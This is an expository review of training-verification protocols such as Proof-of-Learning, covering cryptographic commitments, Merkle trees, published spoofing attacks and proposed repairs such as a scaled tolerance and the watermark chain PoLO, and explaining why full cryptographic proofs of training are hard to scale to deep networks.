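# Cryptographic commitments in training verification, and why full cryptographic proofs are hard to scale to deep networks

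## How can a training run be checked, and why did the first protocol avoid cryptographic proofs?

A training-verification protocol lets one party, the prover, show another, the verifier, that a neural network came from a stated training run, with specified data, algorithm and settings. A trained network is a long list of numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell from the weights alone how they were produced, so the verifier needs other evidence. Protocols differ mainly in what that evidence is. In Proof-of-Learning, the best-known protocol for deep networks, the prover supplies a log of the run and the verifier repeats parts of it. The main alternative is a cryptographic proof of the whole computation, which the verifier can check without repeating any training, but producing the proof takes the prover far more computation than logging the run.

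*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes two uses for verifying a training run. The first is settling ownership disputes. If a model is leaked or stolen and two parties claim it, the one that trained it wants to prove this to a court or another legal body. The second is delegated training, where a model's owner distributes the work to other people's machines. Some of those machines may return wrong results, either through a hardware fault or on purpose, and the owner wants to know before the results go into the model.

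Training checks can also be used for outside audits. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) describes developers who want to show which chips trained a model and for how long, and cloud providers who want to show that nobody used their chips for a large unreported run. In one arrangement it discusses, the developer saves fingerprints of the weights during training along with information about the run, and a computing cluster that both sides trust later checks that this transcript leads to the final weights. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) aims to let readers of a machine-learning paper check what went into a model without paying to train it again.

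The potential cheater's position depends on the setting. A model thief already has the finished weights and needs a plausible training history. A dishonest worker in a delegated training job lacks them and wants to skip the computation. A developer under audit may well have trained the model for exactly as long as claimed, and wants only to omit some data or extra training from the record. Jia and colleagues designed their protocol mostly to guard against the thief.

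### Steps and checkpoints

Training proceeds in small steps. In each one the trainer takes a batch of examples from the dataset, measures the network's average error on it (the loss), computes how the loss would change if each weight moved a little (the gradient), and shifts all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. Write $W_i$ for the weights after step $i$, $\hat{\mathcal{L}}$ for the average loss on the batch and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the length of the shift. Then

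$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta \, \nabla_{W_{i-1}} \hat{\mathcal{L}}_{i-1}$$

This is stochastic gradient descent, "stochastic" because the examples in each batch are chosen at random. One pass through the dataset is an epoch. The main worked example here is ResNet-20, a small image classifier with about 270,000 weights, which Jia and colleagues trained on the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset. With batches of 128 pictures, each epoch takes 390 steps, so 200 epochs take 78,000.

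A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in the run, along with any running averages the training algorithm carries from step to step. Trainers already save checkpoints so that they don't lose all their progress in a crash. Each training step depends only on the current weights and averages, the batch and the settings, so a verifier who has one checkpoint and the batches that followed it can recompute the next checkpoint without going back to the beginning.

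### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, typically 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

A commitment is a short value that fixes a piece of data now, so that its owner can reveal the data later and prove that it hasn't changed. It must be *binding*, meaning that the owner cannot open it to anything but the original data, and *hiding*, meaning that nobody can learn the data from it before the owner opens it. One simple construction is to draw a long random number $r$ and publish the hash of $r$ and the data $x$, $c = H(r \,\|\, x)$. To open the commitment, the owner reveals $r$ and $x$, and anyone can recompute the hash. The random number is needed for hiding. If the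 owner published $H(x)$ alone, a rival who suspected that $x$ was a certain public dataset could hash that dataset and compare.

A training run uses many batches, but a verifier usually wants to see only a few. The prover can commit to every batch at once with a Merkle tree. For a run with $2^{20}$ batches (about a million), the prover hashes each batch, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves $2^{19}$ hashes. After 20 rounds of pairing, a single 32-byte hash remains. This hash, called the root, commits the prover to all the batches and their order.

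Suppose the verifier now asks for batch number 700,000. The prover sends the batch and one neighbouring hash from each of the 20 levels below the root. The verifier hashes the batch, combines the result with the first neighbour and hashes again, then repeats this step with each remaining neighbour. The final hash must match the published root. The 20 neighbours take 20 × 32 = 640 bytes, compared with about 33 million bytes for the full list of batch hashes. A run twice as long would add one level, or 32 bytes.

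A commitment fixes what the prover can show later, but it doesn't establish that the data is genuine or that anyone trained on it. It is useful because the prover has to commit before the verifier chooses what to look at. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that uses this order for inference, the running of a finished network on a query. The prover commits to the value of every neuron. The verifier then picks a random path from an output neuron back to the input, and the prover opens the values along the path so that the verifier can check the arithmetic at each neuron.

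A protocol's value depends on its soundness. A sound protocol accepts a false claim only with a small probability, which its designers can state. A complete protocol accepts honest claims. Liu and Sharma prove that their verifier accepts, with probability 1, a record free of invalid updates. Under their assumptions about the attacker, they also prove an upper bound on the probability that it accepts a record with at least a given number of invalid updates. This bound covers every attack the assumptions allow, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. A list of attacks that failed in the laboratory is much weaker evidence, and this difference matters a good deal for Proof-of-Learning.

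A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about private data is true without revealing anything else about that data. For training, the statement would be that running a stated algorithm on the committed dataset produces the committed weights.

### What the prover logs

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) credits Proof-of-Learning with the idea that a trainer should prove that a particular training process took place, where before one might have reported only a hash of the final model. The proof is a log. Formally it is a tuple of four ordered lists, $(\mathbb{W}, \mathbb{I}, \mathbb{H}, \mathbb{A})$, with one position in each list for every training step:

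- $\mathbb{W}$ holds the weights. The prover stores them every $k$ steps and leaves the other positions empty.
- $\mathbb{I}$ holds the indices of the data points in each batch, so that the verifier knows which examples the prover used and in what order.
- $\mathbb{H}$ holds a signature of each batch, which Jia and colleagues write as a function $h$ of the data.
- $\mathbb{A}$ holds auxiliary information, such as the learning rate at each step, the architecture, the optimizer and the loss function.

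The prover fills these lists while training as usual. When training ends, it encrypts the whole record with the verifier's public key so that nobody else can copy it. It then signs the result with its own private key and publishes it with a timestamp or in a public ledger. The timestamp defends against replay, in which a thief presents the victim's record as his own and claims to have published it first.

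If the dataset is private, the prover can publish only the batch signatures and hand over the data when the verifier asks for it. Jia and colleagues call this lazy verification. Without the signatures, a dishonest prover could publish a fabricated series of checkpoints and look for data to fit them afterwards.

### What the verifier repeats

Verification then goes as follows.

1. The verifier checks the prover's signature and decrypts the record.
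2. It checks where the starting weights came from. They must either look like a fresh random draw or come with a Proof-of-Learning of their own.
3. For every epoch, it measures the distance between each checkpoint and the next, and sorts these updates by size.
4. It takes the $Q$ largest updates of the epoch. For each, it checks the batch data against the signature, loads the earlier checkpoint $W_t$ and trains for $k$ steps with the logged batches and settings, which gives its own version $W'_{t+k}$.
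5. It compares this with the checkpoint in the log and accepts the segment if $d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) \le \delta$, where $d$ is a distance between two sets of weights and $\delta$ is the tolerance. One failed segment sinks the whole record.

To check that the starting weights are random, the verifier applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard statistical test of whether numbers come from a given distribution, to each layer of the network. In the experiments, at least one layer failed the test after about 7 training steps for ResNet-20, and after a single step for ResNet-50, a deeper network trained on the harder CIFAR-100 dataset. At that point, both networks still classified pictures hardly better than chance. A thief therefore cannot easily pass off a stolen, finished model as a random starting point.

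A model that starts from an earlier model needs a chain of such proofs, and the chance that the whole chain passes is the product of the chances for each proof. If an honest prover passes each one 95% of the time, a chain of five passes about 77% of the time. Jia and colleagues list this among the protocol's limitations.

Most of the storage and verification work depends on the interval $k$. The prover stores one checkpoint per $k$ steps, and the verifier repeats $Q \cdot k$ of the $S$ steps in every epoch. The table gives these amounts for the ResNet-20 run, with $Q = 1$ and four bytes per weight. The last column uses Jia and colleagues' formula for the expected share of the dataset that a verifier sees, $1 - (1 - Qk/S)^E$, where $E$ is the number of epochs.

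| Interval $k$ | Checkpoints stored | Storage | Share of training repeated | Share of data shown to the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 0.3% | 40% |
| 10 | 7,800 | 8.4 GB | 2.6% | 99% |
| 39 | 2,000 | 2.2 GB | 10% | practically all |
| 390 (one epoch) | 200 | 0.2 GB | 100% | all |

A prover who saves a checkpoint once per epoch, as many trainers do anyway, needs no extra storage, as Jia and colleagues stress. But at that interval each epoch is a single segment, so a verifier who checks one segment per epoch repeats the entire run. Their formal requirement allows this, since it asks only that verification take no more computation than training on average. For a fixed $Q$, the number of checkpoints times the number of repeated steps is constant, so saving half as many checkpoints doubles the steps the verifier must repeat. Storage also grows with the model. With 2 billion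 weights, a checkpoint takes 8 GB, and saving one every ten steps of a 78,000-step run would take about 62 TB, or half that if the prover rounds the weights to two bytes each, as Jia and colleagues suggest.

Lazy verification delays the disclosure of private data but does not keep the disclosure small. As the last column shows, even a verifier who repeats one step in 390 expects to see 40% of the dataset, because the batches change from epoch to epoch.

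### How the verifier chooses the tolerance

The verifier needs a tolerance because repeating a training run does not give exactly the same weights. Graphics processors and their software libraries introduce small random differences that build up. Jia and colleagues model this noise as a random term $z_t$ added at every step, independent of the others and drawn from the same distribution. They derive that the entropy of the run, a measure of how many different paths it might have taken, grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially. They therefore compare the run segment by segment and never as a whole.

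They measured the effect by retraining from the same initial weights with the same batches. They divided the errors by a reference distance $d_{\text{ref}}$, the average distance between two networks of the same architecture trained independently on the same data. For ResNet-20, this distance was about 71 in the Euclidean norm. When they repeated one step at a time, the largest error was about 0.001 of the reference distance. When they repeated all 78,000 steps in a single run, the error was 0.955, so the copy ended up nearly as far from the original as an unrelated network would have. Software settings that force deterministic operations reduced this to 0.569, but they required much more computation and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. For ResNet-50, these settings did not help.

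The tolerance has to sit between these two quantities,

$$\max_t \varepsilon_{\text{repr}}(t) < \delta < d_{\text{ref}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{repr}}(t)$ is the reproduction error of the segment that starts at step $t$. Below the lower limit the verifier would reject honest provers, and above the upper one it would accept unrelated models. Jia and colleagues suggest the average size of a few gradient updates as a rule of thumb, and add that the law might prescribe acceptable ranges. With short segments the inequality leaves an enormous range, roughly a factor of a thousand at $k = 1$. An honest prover passes anywhere within it. For catching a dishonest one the exact place matters much more, and the inequality gives no guidance there.

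### The claim that spoofing costs as much as training

In this literature, a spoof is a record that passes verification but took less work to produce than honest training. Jia and colleagues assume an attacker who has the final weights, the architecture, the training settings and the full dataset, and lacks only the random choices of the original run, such as the order of the batches. They aim to make the attacker's expected work at least as great as the honest trainer's. They consider four attacks: recreating the original record exactly, finding a different valid record that leads to the same weights, building an invalid record that passes anyway, and making a valid record for a slightly altered copy of the model. They analyse two general methods, working backwards from the stolen weights and working forwards towards them.

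Working backwards means solving the training equation for the earlier weights, that is, finding a $W_{t-1}$ such that

$$W_{t-1} - W_t - \eta \, \nabla_{W_{t-1}} \mathcal{L} = 0$$

No formula for the solution exists, so the attacker has to guess, test and improve. Each test requires a gradient, and computing a gradient is most of the work in a training step, so undoing a step takes at least about as much computation as doing one. With the solver the researchers used, it took ten times as much or more. Taking fewer, larger steps backwards could reduce the computation, but when the researchers tried this on LeNet-5, a very small network for recognising handwritten digits, over 50 steps and with 35 repetitions, the errors grew quickly once the learning rate exceeded $10^{-4}$. They also ran ResNet-20 back for 50 steps from a point 50 steps into training, and the resulting weights did not pass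 the test for a random start.

An attacker working forwards can join two honest pieces of training. He trains a new network from scratch for a short while, then jumps to the stolen weights and fine-tunes them for one epoch, so the record has a legitimate beginning and end. Only one update among many thousands is false. If the verifier repeated one randomly chosen step per epoch, it would hit the false one with a probability of 1 in 390. But the jump is about as large as the distance between two unrelated networks, far larger than any honest update, so a verifier who checks the largest update of each epoch will find it. This is the argument for the top-$Q$ rule, which works very well against this attack.

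The paper has less evidence than its abstract suggests for the general claim that an attacker "needs to perform at least as much work" as training takes. Jia and colleagues conjecture that inverting a training sequence by numerical root-finding, which is only one family of methods, always takes at least as much computation as training, and they say they know of no way to prove it. The defence against forward attacks rests on the top-$Q$ rule, which they acknowledge can be evaded. An attacker who knows $Q$ can use a huge learning rate to make $Q$ honest but oversized updates in each epoch, and the verifier will then use all its checks on those. They propose a larger $Q$, some random checks, or checking the model's accuracy during training. The protocol therefore had no soundness bound from the start, and within two years other researchers, and then some of its own designers, had published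 spoofs that took far less computation than training.

### Why the designers left cryptographic proofs aside

Jia and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs only briefly in their 2021 paper. They write that cryptographers had already built proofs for neural networks, but only for inference, and that those methods required changing the algorithm to suit the proof system. They wanted a protocol that would leave the architecture and training algorithm unchanged, work for any model trained by gradient descent, and add little to the already high cost of training. A log meets all of these requirements, since the trainer changes only what gets written to disk.

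*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), written a year later by largely the same group, plainly gives the better-known reason, that cryptographic proofs do not scale to deep networks. The paper attributes this to the lack of any way to write optimization problems in a form that allows efficient generation of cryptographic proofs. It describes the original decision as trading "rigorous security guarantees for scalability to deep learning", though the group wrote this in hindsight, when they knew how much security had been lost.

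The judgement that cryptographic proofs require too much computation has held up fairly well. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, still describes training as much harder to prove than inference, because it runs for a long time, carries state from step to step, often involves randomness, and is orders of magnitude more complex. Reuel and colleagues say the high computational overhead of zero-knowledge proofs is the obstacle to using them on larger models. Liu and Sharma say such proofs of training are usually too slow to be practical, and their own system from September 2026 still logs the training steps and replays some of them. Researchers have built working proofs of training for some networks, though, so the disagreement is now about how large the overhead is and for which models it is tolerable.

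Proof-of-Learning used cryptography, but not to check the training steps themselves. The prover encrypts and signs the record, a timestamp fixes its date, and the batch signatures in $\mathbb{H}$ tie each step to its data. In the 2022 paper, Fang and colleagues describe those signatures as a cryptographic commitment, which stops the prover from later denying that it used certain data. Together, these measures establish who published the record, when, and with which data. To check whether the training steps lead from one checkpoint to the next, the verifier has to repeat them and accept results within a tolerance. The blog post *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?*, by Fang, Jia and colleagues, calls the protocol "non-cryptographic", but the label fits only this last check.

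For cases where the training data must stay secret even from the verifier, Jia and colleagues suggest extending the protocol with secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute on data without revealing it to each other. This requires more computation. To reduce storage, they also considered saving hashes instead of weights, with each hash covering the current weights and the previous hash, and they cite Merkle trees as the model. They rejected this idea because noise makes the weights the verifier recomputes differ slightly from the prover's. Slightly different weights have entirely different hashes, so the verifier could no longer tell a small discrepancy from a large one. Some hash functions give similar results for similar inputs, but using them would require a bound that works for every combination of $E$, $Q$ and $k$, which they left to later work.

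This objection applies only to a verifier who has just the hash and must match it exactly. A prover could instead commit to all its checkpoints with a Merkle tree, keep the weights, and open the checkpoints at both ends of whichever segment the verifier picks. The verifier would first check the opened weights against the root, which they match exactly because they are the prover's own stored weights. It would then compare them with the weights from its repeated training, under the tolerance $\delta$ as before. This doesn't reduce the prover's storage, as Jia and colleagues wanted, but it prevents the prover from changing a checkpoint once it knows which segment the verifier will repeat.

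## Which assumptions of Proof-of-Learning failed?

When Fang and colleagues re-examined Proof-of-Learning in 2022, they began by asking what would have to be true for the protocol to be secure. They found three assumptions. *Reproducibility* means that a verifier who repeats an honest training step gets nearly the same weights. *Representativeness* means that if the updates the verifier checks are valid, the ones it skips are valid too. *Cheapness* means that nobody can use the finished weights to make a valid record for less than the cost of honest training. (The name is confusing, since the assumption is that cheap records don't exist.)

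Proof-of-Learning would be secure if all three assumptions held. Reproducibility within a tight tolerance would let the verifier tell a valid update from an invalid one. Representativeness would extend this verdict from the checked updates to the whole record, so every accepted record would be valid from beginning to end. The third assumption is that producing such a record takes an attacker at least as much computation as training. The spoofs that Fang and colleagues got to work violate reproducibility and representativeness. All their attempts to break the third assumption failed, but nobody has proved that it holds.

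Like the attacker in the original paper, this attacker has the final weights, the architecture and the training data, but not the random choices of the original run. The attacker also knows $\delta$, $Q$ and the rule for choosing which updates to check. The successful spoofs do not need the training data.

### Reproducibility

Let $\widehat{W}_{t+1}$ be the weights a verifier gets by repeating step $t$ from the same weights, with the same data and settings. Reproducibility requires that every honest run has a bound $\delta$ with

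$$\lVert W_{t+1} - \widehat{W}_{t+1} \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every step } t$$

Any run satisfies the inequality if $\delta$ is large enough, so the inequality alone gives little security. Security depends on whether $\delta$ can be small enough that a verifier who repeats every update accepts only genuine training steps.

A small $\delta$ risks rejecting honest provers, and a large one lets in updates that no training step produced. A single failed segment is enough for rejection, so an honest prover's failure rate per segment must be very low. The ResNet-20 run with a checkpoint every 39 steps has 2,000 segments. If the verifier checks all of them and their errors are independent, an honest prover can fail no more than about one segment in 39,000 to pass the whole run 95% of the time. The tolerance must therefore be large enough to cover very rare noise, which also gives a dishonest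 prover more room to submit false updates.

Fang and colleagues ask whether a best tolerance exists. They consider all the updates an honest trainer might get from a fixed checkpoint, where the updates differ only through noise, and accept those that fall inside a ball around the average. The ball contains practically none of the updates when its radius is zero and practically all of them when its radius is huge. As the radius grows, the share inside increases without jumps, provided the noise is spread smoothly and not concentrated on single points. Lemma 1 therefore concludes that for any required acceptance rate $\tau$, there is a smallest radius at which the share reaches $\tau$. A corollary extends this result from Euclidean distance to the other distances in common use, including cosine similarity, which compares only directions.

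Lemma 2 is the equivalent result for spoofed updates. If they also follow a smooth distribution at that checkpoint, there is a largest radius that accepts at most a share $\lambda$ of them. For example, if 99% of honest updates lie within 0.8 of the average and 1% of spoofed updates lie within 1.5, any tolerance between 0.8 and 1.5 accepts at least 99% of the honest updates and at most 1% of the spoofed ones. But if 1% of the spoofed updates lie within 0.3, any tolerance large enough to accept 99% of the honest updates also accepts more than 1% of the spoofed ones.

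Both lemmas prove that a number exists without giving a way to find it. To compute the radius in Lemma 1, the verifier would need the distribution of the noise at that checkpoint, which depends on the prover's hardware and software and can change during training. It would also need the average honest update, but it has only one update from the log and one from its own repetition. The original protocol avoided these requirements by assuming that the noise has the same distribution at every step, so that one fixed $\delta$ would be enough. Lemma 2 also relies on a distribution that describes attackers, which seems to me a harder difficulty to remove than the first because an attacker can pick whichever updates suit him. Fang and colleagues leave open how to construct the best tolerance and whether an attacker could get past it.

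A fixed $\delta$ was far too loose. Fang and colleagues tested the protocol on ResNet-20 with CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100, training for 200 epochs and repeating the experiments five times. They set $\delta$ at 0.8% of the reference distance, the average distance between two independently trained networks. Their spoof violates reproducibility, yet it passed on both networks even when the verifier repeated every update in the record, so checking more updates doesn't stop it. Lowering $\delta$ isn't a reliable defence either, because the verifier may start to reject honest provers before it rejects the spoof.

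### What the spoofs cost

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presented the first published spoofs. Fang and colleagues report that neither they nor Zhang's group could get one of these attacks to work. Another worked, but on CIFAR-100 it needed a checkpoint interval of $k = 100$ steps and a tolerance of 10% of the reference distance, and it failed when both were ten times smaller. Since the verifier sets $k$, it could block this attack by requiring more frequent checkpoints. Fang and colleagues include the designers of Proof-of-Learning, who had some interest in finding fault with the first successful attack on it. For instance, they object that Zhang's attacker knows $\delta$, although their own attacker knows it too. Still, they went on to publish a spoof that damages the protocol much more.

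The table compares the amounts of computation using their method of counting. The unit is a forward pass, in which the network processes its input once without changing any weights. An honest training step takes about three units, one for the forward pass and two for the gradient. In Zhang's attacks, $n$ is the number of optimisation rounds. The last column uses the lowest possible $n$, so the real figures for those attacks are higher.

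| Method | Forward passes per segment | With $k = 100$, $n = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Honest training | $3k$ | 300 |
| Zhang and colleagues, attack that worked | at least $(43n + 1)k$ | 4,400 |
| Zhang and colleagues, parallel version | at least $43n + 1$ | 44 |
| Fang and colleagues, spoof against reproducibility | at most 1 | 1 |

For a record of the same length, the attack that worked for Zhang's group takes about fifteen times as much computation as honest training, so it saves work only if the false record is much shorter than the true one. The newer spoof takes at most 1/300 of the honest work in this example. Even that fraction is too high, because Fang and colleagues count a forward pass as roughly one operation per weight, whereas a convolutional network such as ResNet-20 uses each weight many times for every picture.

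### Representativeness

A verifier who wants to save work has to skip some updates. Fang and colleagues call a set $\mathbb{S}$ of updates representative if, whenever any update in the record is invalid, at least one update in $\mathbb{S}$ is invalid as well. Writing $g_i$ for the logged update and $g'_i$ for the verifier's repetition of it, the condition is

$$\exists\, i:\ \lVert g_i - g'_i \rVert > \delta_i \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \exists\, g_j \in \mathbb{S}:\ \lVert g_j - g'_j \rVert > \delta_j$$

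One assumption is that every record has a representative set smaller than itself. By definition, checking a representative set is as good as checking the whole record.

Taken literally, the assumption that a representative set of updates exists is almost always true. If a record contains an invalid update, that update alone forms a representative set, and if it contains none, any set will do. It is hard to choose the set without already knowing which updates are invalid, and with less work than checking everything. Fang and colleagues argue that the chosen updates would have to carry information about the others. They might be updates that training needed to reach the final weights, or updates that could not have occurred if an earlier one had been wrong. A rule for finding them would have to be based on how updates relate to each other. Researchers who study training algorithms have long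 worked on similar questions, but nobody has such a rule.

The top-$Q$ rule is based on the size of each update separately, which is not necessarily related to whether the other updates are valid. The rule catches a single big jump to the stolen weights, but a prover controls the sizes of its own updates and can therefore influence which ones the verifier checks.

The spoof against representativeness passed every time on both networks when the verifier checked the five largest updates per epoch. The attacker has to train the checked segments honestly, and with a checkpoint every 10 steps, these make up 50 of the 390 steps in an epoch. At that interval, by the same count as in the table, this spoof takes about 16% of the computation of honest training, compared with about 3% for the spoof against reproducibility. The verifier would have caught the spoof by checking more updates than the attacker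 expected. A verifier could also choose the updates at random, in which case it might catch a false update but wouldn't be certain to.

### Cheapness

The first two assumptions concern invalid records that pass. Cheapness concerns valid ones. Let $A_{D,W_T}$ be the set of all valid records that use dataset $D$ and end in the weights $W_T$, and let $C$ be the cost of producing a record. Cheapness states that for every algorithm $F$ that takes the data and the final weights and outputs a valid record,

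$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(F(D, W_T))\big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{P} \sim A_{D,W_T}}\big[C(\mathcal{P})\big]$$

where the right-hand side is the average cost of a record from honest training. If this holds, knowing the answer gives a thief no discount on showing the working.

To prove it, one would have to rule out every possible algorithm $F$, including those nobody has invented. This is difficult because of the shape of the loss. In a convex problem, the loss forms a bowl with a single lowest point, and everyone who trains long enough ends up there. The loss of a deep network is non-convex, with many low points, called local minima, and many valid paths to each. A proof would have to show that knowing the position of one minimum doesn't help in finding a valid path to it with little computation. Nobody can prove or refute this with current theory. An algorithm that found such paths would also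 matter outside Proof-of-Learning, because it would be a perfect form of knowledge transfer. Most existing transfer methods copy a network's behaviour on its task without reproducing its exact weights.

Fang and colleagues proved two lemmas that apply to any algorithm for producing valid records with less compute than honest training. The first shows that if honest training uses about the same amount of compute on every run, an algorithm that reliably uses less must mostly produce records that honest training would rarely produce. A verifier might some day use this difference to detect such an algorithm. The second shows that repeatedly sampling honest records, in the hope of a valid one that happened to need little compute, is a poor strategy. If the compute used by honest training has a standard deviation of 5% of its average, it takes at least 110 samples to have a two-thirds chance of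 getting a valid record that used half the average. The second lemma doesn't limit algorithms that do something cleverer than repeated sampling.

The remaining evidence is experimental and favours the protocol. For ResNet-20, the reference distance is about 71, which is larger than the norm of one network's weights (their distance from zero), about 55. For ResNet-50, the figures are 58 and 45. In both cases, the angle between the weights of two independently trained networks is roughly 80 degrees, so they point in nearly unrelated directions. An attacker therefore cannot expect to reach the stolen weights just by training another network.

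Fang and colleagues also tried three ways of rebuilding a valid path from a new starting point to the stolen weights, but none worked.

- They tried reordering the real training data. At the start of training and again after 200 epochs, they tested every example in the dataset, and none moved the network closer to the target.
- They tried inventing training data. The two goals, training properly on the data and approaching the target, mostly worked against each other.
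- They tried altering the update rule, which the protocol does not even allow. The distance to the target fell steadily, but it was still well above zero after 200 epochs, by which time the attacker had spent as much as an honest trainer.

These are failed attacks by a single group, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks may exist. I would conclude only that there is no known way to produce a valid record with little computation, which is much weaker than a security guarantee. This result also gives little protection at present, because attackers have no reason to look for such a method while invalid records made with little computation pass verification. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently prove the verification robust, and they suggest adding cryptographic commitments.

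### Repairs without new cryptography

Fang and colleagues also propose a better tolerance. A fixed $\delta$ measures error in absolute terms, so an error that hardly matters in a large update may be bigger than the whole of a small one. They therefore scale the tolerance to the size of the update and accept it only if

$$\lVert g - g' \rVert < \alpha \, \min\big(\lVert g \rVert, \lVert g' \rVert\big)$$

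This also limits how far the two updates may differ in direction. They prove that for any angle there is an $\alpha$ that keeps the difference below it. With $\alpha = 1$, which they used in their tests, the angle is always less than 60 degrees, because the angle opposite the shortest side of a triangle cannot be larger than that. This is a significant restriction for networks of this size, where two random directions are almost exactly perpendicular.

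In the tests, the scaled tolerance rejected both Fang and colleagues' own spoof against reproducibility and the one from Zhang's group. It accepted a network honestly trained with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual in all five runs. This repair requires the least extra work of those proposed and clearly improves on a fixed $\delta$. But the proof covers only the geometry. Fang and colleagues have not proved that the new tolerance is the best one or that no other spoof gets past it, and it does not improve the choice of updates to check.

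*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) abandons the approach of repeating the prover's steps on the prover's data. *Provenance of Training without Training Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) had offered an alternative, which was to judge a record by statistics of its checkpoints, such as the largest distance between neighbouring ones. This failed when Chang and colleagues tested six such properties with checkpoints five epochs apart. A forged record matched the honest one on five properties and appeared more honest than it on the sixth.

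They therefore looked for a difference that any forgery within a stated class must show. Their attacker is stronger than the one in the 2022 paper, since he knows the training algorithm in full, down to the random seed. They make two assumptions about what he can't do. Unless he builds the stolen weights into his training algorithm, he cannot reach them for less than an honest trainer would spend. And he cannot find data that produces a chosen update for less than the cost of computing the update, unless the algorithm gives the same update for any data. Under these assumptions they prove, for attackers who use genuine data but manipulate the algorithm, that

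$$I(D; T) > I(D^{(M)}; T^{(M)})$$

Here $T$ is the series of checkpoints, $(M)$ marks the forged record, and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Honest checkpoints thus reveal more about the data behind them than forged ones do. The proof reduces this claim to comparing how much the updates vary with the data, then relies on an informal argument that an algorithm pulled towards a fixed target must vary less. I find this plausible, but the two assumptions do not strictly imply it.

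Nobody can measure mutual information for objects with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, so the scheme instead uses trajectory matching, a method for compressing datasets. The verifier starts from checkpoints in the record and adjusts a small set of artificial images until training on them leads to roughly the same later checkpoints. It then trains three new networks on those images and measures their accuracy on real test data. If the checkpoints came from honest training, the artificial images should contain useful information about the real ones. Among competing records, the verifier chooses the one whose images give the highest accuracy.

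This part has only been tested experimentally. Chang and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three networks, the largest being ResNet34, against seven forged records. With the largest set of artificial pictures in each setting, the honest record's accuracy was always higher, at 1.07 to 1.41 times that of the best forgery. The margin tended to grow with the size of the network and the difficulty of the dataset. With smaller sets, a forgery had the highest accuracy in 6 of the 16 combinations they report. A verifier would need to know in advance how many pictures are enough, and using more pictures requires more computation.

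The scheme also only picks the best of several records, so it would pick a winner even if all of them were forged. That suits a court with two claimants, but is of little use to an auditor who has a single developer's record and wants to know whether it is true.

*PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the repeated steps with a chain of watermarks. A watermark is a string of bits hidden in a network's weights, which anyone with the right key can read.

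1. The prover hashes its latest checkpoint together with its identity, a counter and a secret random number from the verifier.
2. This hash determines the next watermark, its key and the weights that will carry it.
3. The prover trains with an extra term in the loss that pulls those weights towards the watermark, until at least 99% of the bits read back correctly. It then saves a checkpoint and starts again.
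4. To check one link, the verifier takes two neighbouring checkpoints, computes the expected watermark from the earlier one and reads the actual watermark from the later one. It accepts if at least 70% of the bits match and the model is accurate enough on a public test set.

The verifier never sees the training data and doesn't repeat any training. Across the eight combinations of network and dataset, verification took between 1.4% and 20% of the training time, a wider range than the 1.5% to 10% given in the abstract. In a short fine-tuning run of LLaMA-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, verification took less than a minute, compared with 77 minutes for a verifier who repeated the steps.

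PoLO's security has much less support. Deng and colleagues define security through a game that an attacker wins by forging a link with less work than honest training would take, but they give only a brief argument that PoLO meets this definition, based on the security of the hash function. A secure hash prevents an attacker from choosing his watermark freely. However, the whole scheme depends on how much work he needs to put a given watermark into a network, which the hash does not determine.

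Their experiments leave this open too. Forging a proof by fine-tuning took between 1.03 and 4.5 times as long as honest training, but the researchers fixed the number of fine-tuning rounds themselves, so a faster version of the attack may be possible. Forging one by editing the weights directly took less than six minutes in every case and usually ruined the model's accuracy. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, though, accuracy fell only from 92% to about 80%, so whether that forgery would be accepted depends on how strict the verifier is.

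The abstract also states that the owner's watermark remains over 90% readable after attacks. This is true for direct editing, but after fine-tuning, readability fell below the 70% needed for acceptance in 4 of 24 configurations, and to 63.5% in the worst. In those cases, the verifier would not recognise the owner's mark in the stolen copy. A lower threshold might fix this, since an unrelated network should match close to 50% of the bits, but Deng and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to later work.

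The spoofs against Proof-of-Learning don't work on PoLO because its verifier no longer repeats training updates, but this also means that PoLO establishes less. A valid chain is evidence that someone worked on the model in a certain order, but not of which data they used or whether the stated training algorithm produced the weights.

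## Which weaknesses does a commitment remove, and which does it leave?

Fang and colleagues end their paper by proposing to rely more on cryptography. The prover would keep its data private but commit to it, timestamp the record, and extend commitments to other parts of the protocol. They hope this would give some analytical guarantees based on the properties of a hash function.

They work out only the data part in any detail. It is essentially lazy verification, in which the prover sends a batch over a secure channel when the verifier asks for it. They argue that there is no need to publish the data.

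The original protocol already fixed the whole record from the day of publication. If the prover commits to each item separately, it can also open one item without handing over the rest, and it can publish the hashes during or before the run. A prover that commits early knows little about how the run will turn out or what the verifier will check, so it has less room to tailor the record.

### What the prover can no longer change

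Committing to the batches stops a prover from choosing its data after it learns which segments the verifier will repeat. In the ResNet-20 run, with a checkpoint every 10 steps, a verifier that repeats one segment per epoch checks 200 of the 7,800 segments. A prover that has committed needs suitable data for all 7,800 before it submits anything, whereas one that hasn't could wait for the verifier's choice and then look for data to fit only those 200. Fang and colleagues found that the attacks by Zhang's group depend on the training data, and they say more analysis is needed of the resources required to synthesise data for such an attack.

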